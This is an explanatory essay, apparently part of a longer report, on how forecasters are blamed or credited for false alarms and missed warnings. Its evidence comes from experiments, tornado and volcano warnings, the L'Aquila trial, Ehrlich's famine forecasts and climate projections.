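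The researchers also surveyed 450 Americans about COVID-19 measures in January 2021, near one of the worst peaks of the pandemic. The worse people thought the pandemic had been, the less they saw the measures as overreactions. *Intuitive Judgments of “Overreaction” and Their Relationship to Compliance* (2021), the journal version of this work, reports that people who saw overreaction were more likely to admit breaking the rules. This is only a correlation, and people who disliked the rules may have played down the pandemic to justify ignoring them.

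COVID-19 also produced evidence of a penalty for doing too little. *Hindsight Bias and Trust in Government* surveyed Americans at the peak of the first wave about which restrictions they had supported at its start. On average, people remembered supporting much stricter measures than they actually had. A randomised part of the survey showed that this false memory reduced trust in government. Someone who remembers having seen the danger coming will be less forgiving of an official who didn't, even if they agreed at the time.

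### Does it help to state the probability?

A forecaster might protect herself by saying how unlikely the disaster is. In Study 9 of *Crying wolf*, participants judged someone who had warned of a disaster that never came. They trusted her more and blamed her less if she had made clear that the risk was unlikely but worth addressing. This is probably because she had led everyone to expect no disaster.

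Forecasters who call a disaster "unlikely" can lose credibility if it happens. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018), in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, had 291 people read about a volcanologist who estimated how far lava would flow from an erupting volcano. Some read that it was "unlikely" to reach 3.5 kilometres, some that there was a "20% likelihood", and others read both phrases together. The lava then flowed further than that, and the volcanologist lost credibility in every group. She lost the most if she had said "unlikely" and the least if she had given only the number.

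An earlier paper by the same team, *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, found that giving a numerical probability protected forecasters when an improbable event happened, but not when a probable one failed to happen, which is a false alarm. If a predicted flood doesn't come, a forecaster who said "80%" is no better off than one who said "likely". The warner in Study 9 probably benefited from having called the risk low, whether or not she used a number.

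Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that giving a number can even hurt a forecaster's credibility. They asked 258 people to judge a financial adviser who had said either that a stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially or that it had "about a 20% chance" of doing so. The adviser who gave the number was judged more credible than the one who said "unlikely" when the stock rose, but less credible when it fell. There was no such difference between "likely" and "about a 70% chance". Collins and Mandel explain that "unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening, and so sounds like advice to ignore the possibility, whereas "a 20% chance" leaves the advice open.

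This means that calling a disaster "unlikely" helps a forecaster's reputation more in quiet years, and hurts it more when a disaster happens, than saying there is "a 5% chance". Since quiet years are much more common, a forecaster who cares only about her own reputation may prefer "unlikely", even if the number would be more useful to the public.

Giving people the probability of a disaster seems to be more useful than giving them only a recommendation. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) tested this with a 100-round game in which students could pay 75 tokens to avoid a possible loss of 100. The chance of a loss changed every round and averaged 50%, so without a forecast it was best to take the risk. Paying made sense only in rounds where the chance was above 75%. In those rounds, students who saw the probability paid 88% of the time, those who saw only a recommendation paid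 62% of the time, and those who saw both paid 82% of the time. In rounds where it was better to take the risk, students who saw only a recommendation did so slightly more often than those who saw the probability (86% against 81%).

Students became less willing to follow a warning as the number of wrong forecasts grew, especially if they had seen only recommendations. Bolton and Katok interpret this as a cry-wolf effect and suggest that people lose more trust in a flat recommendation because it conveys false certainty. Explaining how the recommendations were calculated made little difference.

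The game differs from a real disaster, though. Warnings were appropriate only when a loss was more than 75% likely, so most of them came true. A forecaster who warns of 5% risks would be right far less often. Bolton and Katok also counted warnings that no loss followed together with losses that followed advice to take the risk, so the decline in trust can't be attributed to false alarms alone. They measured whether students followed advice, not whom they blamed, and a student might have ignored a recommendation without thinking less of its source.

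### Blame for staying silent

None of these experiments compares a forecaster who warned of a disaster that did not happen with one who failed to warn of a disaster that did. Such comparisons seem to be scarce, but any claim that people punish one error more than the other depends on them. The judges and lawyers in Study 8 compared two people who had both warned, so the study shows that a false alarm is worse for a reputation than a correct warning, but not that it is worse than a failure to warn.

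The scenarios in *Crying wolf* also made it unusually safe to stay silent. The local politicians imagined that nobody else knew about the threat to their town's revenue, so nobody could have blamed them for keeping quiet. A volcanologist whose job is to watch a particular volcano can't count on avoiding blame that way. The studies are therefore better evidence about people who can choose whether to speak up than about officials who have a duty to warn.

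Some evidence suggests that people judge failures to predict disasters harshly. In experiments on terrorism published in 2011, blame after an attack depended on how severe and upsetting it was, and didn't change when people were reminded how improbable it had been. An official who had correctly judged an attack to be very unlikely could therefore expect as much blame as one who had ignored an obvious danger. The experiments didn't include a comparable false alarm, so they can't settle the question either.

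Observers may even prefer people who make the worse decision. Dorison (2023) argues in *Reputational Rationality Theory* that psychologists have studied whether decisions are sound but neglected how they look to others. People tend to like those who think as they do, and they treat a decision as a sign of character. Dorison (2022), in *A reputational perspective on rational framing effects*, applies this to people's tendency to take more risks when the same choice is described in terms of losses rather than gains. Psychologists usually call this tendency irrational, but Dorison and a co-author had found that observers penalised people who did not show it. If most people ignore a 5% risk, a forecaster who takes it seriously may seem odd, and less sensible than one who ignores it. The theory predicts this, but these papers do not test it on warnings of disaster.

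A better experiment would have four groups of people each read a different version of a story about the same 5% risk. The forecaster would warn of the disaster in two versions and say nothing in the other two, and the disaster would happen in one version of each pair. Participants would be told what she knew at the time and would rate her on a single scale from blame to credit. Their ratings would provide estimates of the four amounts that determine a private warning threshold. Researchers could then vary the probability and the stakes, to see whether blame for a miss increases with the number of deaths and whether blame for a false alarm increases with the money wasted.

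Participants in these experiments lose nothing themselves. Reading about a flooded town or a wasted $10 billion doesn't take away their house or raise their taxes. Most of the people in *Crying wolf* were likewise imagining warnings they would never have to give. These experiments can show which way people lean, but not whether a forecaster would lose her job over a false alarm.

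## What do errors cost weather, earthquake and volcano forecasters?

Unlike the laboratory experiments, weather services provide thousands of real warnings, each with a place and a deadline. Most tornado warnings from the US National Weather Service are false alarms. *False alarms and close calls* (Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues, 2007) puts the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that turn out to be false, at 76% in 2003. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that about three in four warnings are false and about seven in ten tornadoes get a warning. That makes roughly 70 hits, 30 misses and 210 false alarms for every 100 tornadoes.

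Seven false alarms for every miss may be a sensible balance, since sheltering for half an hour is a minor inconvenience and a tornado can kill. The official count also exaggerates the problem, because a warning counts as false even if a tornado touches down just outside the warned area or just after the warning expires. But the Service judges its forecasters partly by this count, and it aimed to cut the false-alarm ratio to 70% by 2010. Since 2012, both the ratio and the share of tornadoes that get a warning have fallen. Lim and colleagues link this to a greater emphasis on avoiding false alarms. An agency can therefore raise its forecasters' private warning threshold just by giving more weight to false alarms.

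### Do false alarms make tornadoes deadlier?

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After adjusting for other differences, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%.

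However, Simmons and Sutter concluded that the Service couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to avoid false alarms, because false alarms and warning times had effects of about the same size. Its warning threshold seems to have been about right for saving lives, though this doesn't count the time people lose by sheltering.

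Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a warning in their area about what they did in response, which casualty figures can't show. Their estimates imply that the odds of someone taking protective action were about 18% lower in a county whose false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher. If half the people acted in the county with the lower ratio, about 45% would act in the other.

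People in counties with more false alarms didn't believe they had more of them. Almost two-thirds of those interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. People seem unlikely to lose trust because of false alarms they didn't notice, so some other difference between the counties may explain part of the result. Trainor and colleagues also urge caution about the result, and list earlier studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes that found no cry-wolf effect.

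Lim and colleagues found none either, in four surveys of about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. About 87% of the warnings in respondents' counties were false, but respondents guessed 39% on average. The true ratio did not predict whether they had taken shelter or other action. The surveys' margins of error rule out an effect as large as the one Trainor and colleagues estimated, so the two studies disagree. One possible reason is that Lim and colleagues asked about past tornadoes in general, which people may have remembered less accurately.

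Lim and colleagues also asked people how they would react to a false alarm. Respondents expected to feel relieved and grateful, and no angrier than during the warning itself. About 44% said they would be more critical of future warnings, but 58% said they would be more likely to listen to them and follow instructions (respondents could agree with both). This suggests that the reputational penalty for a false alarm is fairly mild, at least for an official forecaster.

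The penalty for a false alarm may depend on whether people think the warning was reasonable. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, most of those who understood the term also volunteered a view about blame. Some said forecasters had been right to warn even though nothing happened, while others said forecasters had lied or didn't know what they were talking about.

Far fewer researchers have studied misses. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that people who thought the warning system produced more false alarms or more misses trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would respond to a future warning. The survey covered 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions (described in Ripberger and colleagues' 2013 conference paper). Respondents were answering about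 a hypothetical warning, and those who already distrusted the Service may have been quicker to notice its mistakes.

### Experiments with repeated warnings

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can decide who gets the false alarms. In LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, 354 students played the manager of a company that keeps roads free of ice. Each night they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. A computer advised them when to salt, but it used a different threshold for different groups:

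| Computer advised salt at | Share of warnings that were false | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that the advice did not change what students did. Students who got the most false alarms trusted the advice least and mostly ignored it. But compliance was also poor in the group with the fewest false alarms, perhaps because so many frosts came without a warning. Moving the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference.

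Even the best possible advice, given at a 20% chance of frost, was a false alarm 64% of the time. A forecaster could look more accurate by raising the threshold to 40%, and students would trust her slightly more, but they would lose more money if they followed her advice. It was more useful to tell students the probability of frost as well, which saved them about $50 a night on average, roughly as much as moving from the worst of the four thresholds to the best. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes similar experiments in which people trusted tornado warnings more if they included probabilities.

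Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, tested false alarms and misses separately. They gave 2,000 people in Britain 500 points, worth £5, for each of ten imaginary seasons. Extreme weather would wipe out the points unless the person had bought protection. For the first nine seasons, one group got accurate forecasts, another got false alarms in 48% of seasons, and a third got misses in 47%. In the tenth season everyone got an accurate forecast and named the most they would pay for protection:

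| Earlier forecasts | Average offer after a warning | Average offer without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 | 170 |
| Many false alarms | 305 | 170 |
| Many misses | 349 | 202 |

False alarms had a small but real cry-wolf effect, lowering what people would pay for protection after a warning by 25 points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. In the false-alarm group, extreme weather had followed only 42% of warnings, compared with 75% in the accurate group. Someone who relied entirely on that record and valued protection at its average benefit would have offered about 160 points less, so people penalized the forecaster much less than its record warranted.

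Misses, by contrast, made people spend more on protection, whether or not there was a warning, even though they trusted the forecasts less. The effect of a miss faded, while false alarms in the first three seasons had about as much effect as recent ones. A forecaster who misses a disaster may therefore lose respect, but people may heed her next warning more.

However, these false alarms came from forecasts that gave a 60–85% chance of extreme weather when the true chance was 15–40%. The experiment shows how people respond to a forecaster who exaggerates, but not how they respond when a forecaster honestly gives a 5% chance and, as usually happens, the event doesn't occur.

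People can also respond less to warnings without losing faith in their accuracy. *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine* uses location data from 17 million mobile devices to show that people reacted less to air-raid alerts as the war went on, and that the alerts' accuracy didn't explain the decline. Fatigue may explain it instead. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (2026) reports on a 2025 earthquake in Turkey. Among people who got a phone alert but felt no shaking, 398 said they would trust the alerts less and 1,022 said it made no difference. Alerts that arrived after the shaking were especially damaging to trust.

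### Guadeloupe and Nevado del Ruiz

A needless evacuation costs far more than an hour in a storm shelter. In July 1976, La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, began blasting out steam and old rock. People feared that magma would follow, as it had in 1902 on nearby Martinique, where Mount Pelée killed about 28,000 people. Robert Brousse, a volcanologist, reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, which would have meant magma was rising. Claude Allègre, the new director of the Paris institute that monitored the volcano, also took the threat seriously. Haroun Tazieff, who ran the institute's volcano service, insisted there was only steam and no need to evacuate.

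On 15 August the authorities ordered more than 70,000 people to leave, and most stayed away for over three months. The steam explosions continued until the following March, but the major eruption never came, and the supposed fresh glass turned out to be old material.

Tazieff had been right, but Allègre removed him as head of the volcano service that autumn. The forecast was probably not the only reason, since Tazieff had attacked his colleagues in public and left the island during the crisis. Allègre ran the institute for another decade and later became France's education minister. Tazieff's career recovered, and in 1984 he became a junior minister responsible for preventing disasters. The evacuation did the most harm to the people who lost months of work and schooling.

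The Colombian volcano Nevado del Ruiz became restless in late 1984. In October 1985, Colombian geologists presented a map that showed the town of Armero in the path of possible mudflows. On 13 November, a fairly small eruption melted part of the summit ice. The mudflows took more than two hours to reach Armero, and high ground was within walking distance, but no effective evacuation order had reached the town. About 23,000 people died.

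The geologists had identified the danger, so the failure was mainly in communicating it and deciding what to do. Barry Voight, a volcanologist who investigated the disaster, concluded in 1990 that officials had delayed evacuating people largely because they did not want to risk the political and economic damage of a false alarm.

Survivors blamed the government, and mourners at a mass funeral carried a banner with the same accusation. But no scientist or senior official seems to have gone to prison. The mayor of Armero, who had pleaded for help before the eruption, died in the mudflow. Volcanology even gained from the disaster, which led the United States to create a permanent team in 1986 to help other countries monitor dangerous volcanoes.

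Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, cite these two crises as evidence that people forgive false alarms more readily than misses. (They mistakenly place the 1976 evacuation on Saint Vincent, which has a volcano of the same name, and date the Ruiz disaster to 1975.) They note that later researchers judged the evacuation justified, while the failure to warn at Ruiz brought lasting criticism. They are right about how the decisions were judged in the long run, but an official deciding whether to evacuate may care more about how angry residents will be over the next few months.

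Some American officials still seem to reason this way. The Daily Climate's *Local emergency alert systems often go unused, with deadly results* summarises a ProPublica investigation which found that many communities fail to use a federal system for sending emergency alerts to phones, partly because of expensive software, poor training and fear of a backlash over false alarms. Since 2016, officials had failed to send timely alerts through the system in at least 15 major disasters.

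### The L'Aquila trial

In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over an earthquake in the city of L'Aquila. Prosecutors accused them of assessing the risk carelessly and giving residents false reassurance, though many people abroad mistakenly believed that their crime was failing to predict the earthquake.

Small tremors had shaken the area for months before the earthquake. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, was predicting earthquakes from radon gas measurements, and an alarm about the nearby town of Sulmona had proved false. The authorities reported him to prosecutors for spreading panic. On 31 March 2009 they brought members of the national Major Risks Commission to L'Aquila for a meeting. Guido Bertolaso, the head of civil protection, had described the meeting in a recorded phone call as a media operation to calm the public.

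Around the time of the meeting, Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television interviewer that the tremors were a favourable sign because they were releasing energy. He also agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine. He was wrong about the energy, since small tremors release far too little to prevent a large earthquake. On 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

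Prosecutors argued that some victims would normally have gone outside after a strong tremor that night but stayed in bed because of the reassurance. In October 2012 the court sentenced all seven men to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in November 2015.

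After the L'Aquila earthquake, the only sentence that stood was for the official who had told people not to worry. Most series of small tremors end without a large earthquake, so an evacuation would probably have been a false alarm, and nobody could reasonably have demanded one. The case is strong evidence that forecasters are penalized for false reassurance, but much weaker evidence that they are penalized for saying nothing.

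Other forecasters may have learned the cruder lesson that it was safer to warn, because the convictions stood for two years and received far more attention than the acquittals. In January 2013, thousands of people in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany spent a night outdoors after officials passed on a warning of further tremors. No large earthquake followed. It is impossible to know whether the officials would have been calmer without the L'Aquila verdict, but it had given them a good reason to warn. Giuliani's case had given forecasters a reason not to, so in Italy they faced legal risks whether or not they warned.

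### How many false alarms is an eruption worth?

Ardid and colleagues tried to weigh the two errors in money. They tested a computer model that uses seismic data to estimate how likely a volcano is to erupt in the next 48 hours, and ran it on past records from five volcanoes. If each false alarm costs C and a missed eruption costs L, they define the value of the forecasts as

1 − (C × false alarms + L × share of eruptions missed)/L.

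Perfect forecasts score 1, forecasts that are no more useful than never taking precautions score 0, and forecasts that do more harm than good score below 0.

Japan's Mount Ontake erupted in 2014 and killed 63 people. A forecasting model would have warned of the eruption but also raised 40 false alarms, and Ardid and colleagues estimate that acting on it would have cut losses by about 90%. This implies that the 40 false alarms together would have cost about a tenth as much as the eruption, so about 400 false alarms would have cancelled out the benefit.

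The trade-off was closer at Whakaari, a New Zealand island volcano where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019. Ardid and colleagues assumed that a false alarm cost $0.5 million and that one in five missed eruptions caused a $20 million loss, so the average miss cost as much as eight false alarms. Acting on the model would have reduced losses by 36%. But over some periods it would have cost more than doing nothing, because most missed eruptions would have hurt nobody. An official who repeatedly closed the island would have looked wasteful to anyone judging her during those periods.

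The estimates for the five volcanoes support tolerating many false alarms, but not warning at the slightest sign of trouble. At Whakaari, the forecasts were most valuable with a fairly high warning threshold of 0.89 on the model's 0-to-1 scale, which does not measure true probability. Ardid and colleagues recommend starting at about 0.65–0.70, because the best threshold can only be found in hindsight and a lower one stays useful under a wider range of costs.

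These estimates also assume that everyone obeys the warnings. If half the people on Ontake had ignored the alert after so many false alarms, the saving would have been about 40% instead of 90%. That would still be a large benefit. Officials can also close a mountain path whether or not hikers trust the forecast. A larger obstacle may be opposition from tour operators, who lose money every time an island closes.

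The penalty for missing an eruption can be light as well. Families of the Ontake victims sued over the Japan Meteorological Agency's decision to leave its alert at the lowest level. In 2022 a court criticised the agency but awarded the families nothing.

### What a long record provides

The small cry-wolf effects in this field are no reassurance to someone who warns of a single, unprecedented disaster. About 1,200 tornadoes strike the United States each year, so the National Weather Service has hundreds of correct warnings despite its many false alarms. People can't easily replace it with another official source, and few know which forecaster issued a given warning. When a lone forecaster gives a disaster a 5% chance, everyone will know who issued the warning, and that forecaster will probably never have a correct one to point to.

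A long record also lets an agency see which of its forecasters exaggerate. If a quarter of tornado warnings normally come true, an office whose warnings come true only 15% of the time will stand out after about a hundred warnings.

A lone forecaster has no such record, but she can copy some of what works for weather services, such as stating the probability and explaining a false alarm afterwards. Mackie, in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London, advises that people usually respond as well to the next warning if they understand why the last one was false. But a meteorologist can check her explanation against thousands of other storms. A unique catastrophe has no comparable cases, so even a correct explanation of why it didn't happen may sound like an excuse.

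## What do errors cost those who forecast ecological collapse?

Someone who warns of ecological collapse may wait decades to find out whether the warning was right, whereas a tornado forecaster finds out within an hour or so. Even after decades, people may disagree about whether the collapse happened, was prevented, or is still coming.

### Paul Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who specialised in butterflies, became famous for *The Population Bomb* (1968), written with his wife Anne. The Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026) quotes his 1967 forecast that "the world will undergo vast famines" sometime between 1970 and 1985. He expected hundreds of millions of people to die. In the book, they moved the famines to the 1970s and said it was too late for any crash programme to prevent them.

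Famines in the 1970s and 1980s killed a few million people in countries such as Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia. That was only a few per cent of the deaths Ehrlich had forecast, and far fewer than in China's famine around 1960. The world's population has more than doubled since *The Population Bomb* appeared, yet food production kept pace and life expectancy rose almost everywhere, as the historian Paul Sabin recounts in *The Bet* (2013).

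The preparedness paradox can't excuse this forecast's failure, because Ehrlich had said it was too late to prepare. Some evidence against him was also available at the time. Indian farmers were already planting new high-yield wheat when the book came out, and India's wheat harvest grew by more than half between 1965 and 1970.

Many others besides Ehrlich warned of famine. In 1965 *The New Republic* announced that the famine had started, and the American ambassador to India warned senators of "the most colossal catastrophe in history". In economists' models of herding, forecasters who are wrong together share the blame, but in this case almost all of it went to Ehrlich, the most famous of them.

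### The bet with Julian Simon

The economist Julian Simon thought that population growth would make resources cheaper in the long run, because shortages lead people to find new supplies and substitutes. In 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to a bet, letting him choose any raw materials and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper. Simon would pay the difference if the same metals cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less.

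The terms favoured Ehrlich in one respect. Prices can't fall below zero, so his side could lose at most $1,000 plus inflation, while Simon's possible losses had no limit. *Better lucky than good* compares Simon to an investor who sells Ehrlich's metals short.

By October 1990 the metals had lost 36% of their real value, according to Human Progress, a website that documents improvements in living standards. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, which is 36% of the original $1,000 in 1990 money (about $1,600). Many people have since treated the bet as proof that resources are not running out. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, checked how it would have gone in all the other decades since 1900, and found that Ehrlich would usually have won. Human Progress published a reply that measured prices against blue-collar wages instead of inflation.

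| Version of the bet | Period | Share Ehrlich would have won |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation-adjusted, 10 years | 1900–2008 | 61.6% |
| Inflation-adjusted, 25 years | 1900–2008 | 59.5% |
| Relative to wages, 10 years | 1900–2019 | 45.8% |
| Relative to wages, 10 years, without wars | 1900–2019 | 30.1% |

The last row reflects a clause that cancelled the bet if the United States was at war when it ended. The contract adjusted prices for inflation, so the first row is the better test of whether Simon was lucky. He was, though less clearly than the 61.6% figure implies, because the 99 decades that Kiel and colleagues examined overlap, and a single price boom can produce many consecutive wins for Ehrlich. The wage figures measure whether workers could afford more metal. They could, mostly because wages rose so much. According to Human Progress, the metals' price in dollars rose about thirtyfold from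 1900 to 2019. American consumer prices rose about as much, so the real price ended roughly where it began.

The outcome of Ehrlich's bet with Simon on metal prices is weak evidence about famine. Ehrlich dismissed the result by comparing Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and reports, as he passes the tenth floor, that things are going well. Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist, quotes Ehrlich as saying that the metals would go up "eventually". They did go up, and 1998 to 2008 was the best decade for his side in the whole record, but his forecast had no deadline, so it could never have failed.

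Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon a bet on fifteen trends, including global temperature and the area of tropical forest. Simon refused, saying these were only indirect measures of human welfare. He would have lost on eleven of them.

### Prizes and ridicule

The failed forecast did little visible harm to Ehrlich's career. He remained a professor at Stanford and appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than 20 times, according to the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A* with him. In 1990, the year he lost the bet, he won a MacArthur fellowship and the Crafoord Prize, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awards in fields that have no Nobel. The Breakthrough Institute's *Betting Against Apocalyptic Thinking*, a review of Sabin's book, puts the Ehrlichs' prize money in the 1990s at more than $1 million. Over roughly the same years, Simon's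 salary, already below average, fell in real terms. Simon complained that the doomsayers had been wrong for 25 years and that "their credibility and influence waxes even greater".

Simon's complaint goes too far, because the prizes aren't evidence that false alarms are rewarded. Ehrlich had done important research on how plants and insects evolve together, and he might have won as many prizes without the book. But ecologists clearly didn't regard the famine forecast as disqualifying. In the Los Angeles Times' *Bully for Earth* (1991), a columnist passes on a friend's warning that anyone who doubts Ehrlich will end up "standing all alone at the cocktail party".

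People in other circles treated Ehrlich as a joke. Richard Posner, a conservative judge, wrote that Ehrlich's false alarms had helped those who think environmentalism is a "lunatic movement". When Ehrlich died in March 2026, the Washington Examiner called him "a professional misanthrope", and a Bloomberg column was headlined *Paul Ehrlich's Population Predictions Were Wrong. And Harmful* (Moss, 2026). Population Connection, a campaign group he had co-founded, remembered him as a "highly published and decorated biologist" (Nater, 2026).

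Simon's admirers were forgiving too. In 1996 he bet a forestry professor that the real price of timber would fall over five years, but he conceded after one year. Few people who cite his winning bet against Ehrlich mention that he lost this one.

Ehrlich's reputation did suffer, but mainly among people whose good opinion he didn't need, and mostly after the forecast had made him famous. The errors hurt others more. Sabin argues that the failed famine forecasts damaged the credibility of scientists who later warned about climate change, since conservatives often cite the bet to discredit them. This is plausible but hard to measure, because many of those critics had economic and political reasons to oppose climate policy anyway. Danny Dorling's *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026) adds that the book's emphasis on population influenced oppressive policies in some countries.

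### Was *The Limits to Growth* wrong?

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) made a different kind of claim from Ehrlich's book, though people often mention the two together. Donella Meadows and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a computer model, World3, to work out how population, industry, food, resources and pollution might affect one another until 2100. In their "standard run", which assumed no major change in policy, industrial output and food per person peaked early in the twenty-first century and population fell later. When they doubled the supply of resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. In other runs, governments limited growth early and there was no collapse.

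The main warning of *The Limits to Growth* (1972) was that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years. That forecast fails only if growth does continue unchanged and the limits haven't been reached by 2072. Critics have nevertheless declared it wrong because the world didn't run out of oil by 1992. That date comes from a table in the book showing how long *known* reserves would last if consumption kept growing. The same table gave 50 years if reserves were five times larger.

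William Nordhaus and other economists made a better objection, that the model left too little room for new technology and for rising prices to make people use less of whatever was scarce. If they were right, the model predicted collapse largely because of its assumptions.

Later comparisons with real data haven't settled the argument. Graham Turner, an Australian scientist, found in 2008 that thirty years of data matched the standard run well. In 2021 Gaya Herrington found that the closest matches were a scenario that ends in collapse and one in which technology prevents the worst of it. The scenarios had barely diverged by then, so a good match shows that the model described growth reasonably well, but not that a collapse will follow.

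Conditions like these do little to protect forecasters in public debate. *The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) treats *The Limits to Growth* as Ehrlich's argument with charts added, and uses both to mock people who now warn about climate change and AI.

### How many environmental alarms were false?

Ehrlich is a memorable example, but one case can't show how often such warnings fail. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless alarms over health or the environment. They judged only four to be genuine. Their list of cases breaks down like this:

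| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 |
| Government took no action | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Precaution would have created another risk | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four were swine flu in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of American maize. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected the disease to return. The disease returned but did much less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather.

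Four false alarms out of 88 is a low count, especially for a list picked by critics of regulation, but it depends heavily on the definition. A warning counted as a false alarm only if it led to government action and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the danger wasn't real. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine, even though frightened parents stopped vaccinating their children. If all the unresolved and unregulated cases were really false alarms, the total would be 47, more than half the list.

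Risks also qualified as real more easily. Hansen and Tickner put acid rain in that category because it had damaged some sensitive mountain forests, though most American forests showed no known harm. By this standard, someone who had predicted the death of forests everywhere would have been right, despite greatly overstating the danger. The categories also don't test whether a precaution cost more than the risk justified, which is what critics of regulation usually complain about.

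The chapter acknowledges that other researchers might classify the cases differently. It shows that many famous "false alarms", including the thinning of the ozone layer and dead zones in the Gulf of Mexico, weren't false. But it can't be used to estimate what share of all environmental warnings are false, because it examined only disputed ones. It also doesn't cover forecasts of famine and overpopulation.

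### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists tend to understate future change, although critics often accuse them of exaggerating to attract attention and funding. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that summarises climate research, projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer ice also shrank faster than the models had projected.

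In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected that sea levels would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. It left out any future acceleration in the flow of the polar ice sheets because models of that process were unreliable. The IPCC disclosed this omission, but anyone who took 59 centimetres as the worst case was misled. Some scientists soon published estimates as high as 2 metres, and in 2013 the IPCC raised the top of its own range to 98 centimetres.

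Brysse and colleagues think that scientists demand more evidence for dramatic conclusions because their profession values restraint. A scientist who sounds emotional can lose standing with colleagues, even if no one outside science attacks them. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that scientists' best guesses were often more dire than the ones they published, and that people who raise false alarms too often stop being believed.

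The evidence for a general bias is weaker than it looks. The reviews that Brysse and colleagues cite draw on much of the same data, and the IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected too much warming and sea-level rise. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 temperature projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched observed temperatures, and fourteen did after correcting for errors in the assumed emissions and other influences on the climate. A reviewer for Science Feedback, a fact-checking site, rejects the idea that scientists completely underestimated climate change and says their projections have been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

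The underestimates were mostly about ice and the sea, and they have a simpler explanation than scientists' reluctance to sound dramatic. If scientists leave out a poorly understood process that can only add to the total, their estimate will be too low.

Freudenburg and Muselli looked for bias in another way. If forecasts are unbiased, new findings should be worse than expected about as often as they are better. They examined reports of new climate findings in American newspapers and found that findings worse than expected outnumbered the others by more than twenty to one. But journalists have an obvious reason to prefer bad news, so a count of all new findings, not just those that reached the newspapers, would be better evidence.

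Individual campaigners are often less restrained than the IPCC. In one collection of 79 public predictions of climate apocalypse, those made before 2000 placed the disaster 22 years away on average, and those made since placed it 21 years away.

### NASA and the ozone hole that didn't open

A false alarm in 1992 shows how scientists can learn restraint. That February, NASA announced that a severe ozone hole might open over the Arctic in the spring, after its aircraft found high levels of ozone-destroying chlorine compounds. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of creating panic for ideological reasons, and a scientist at another government agency implied that the work was "Chicken Little research". According to Brysse and colleagues, a NASA spokesman said the agency would put out no more press releases "until we have a complete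 story to tell".

NASA had said only that an ozone hole over the Arctic was possible, and the chemistry behind its warning was right. A hole did open there in 2011, after an unusually cold winter. The warning was also useful, because within days President George H. W. Bush moved up the deadline for phasing out ozone-destroying chemicals in the United States to the end of 1995.

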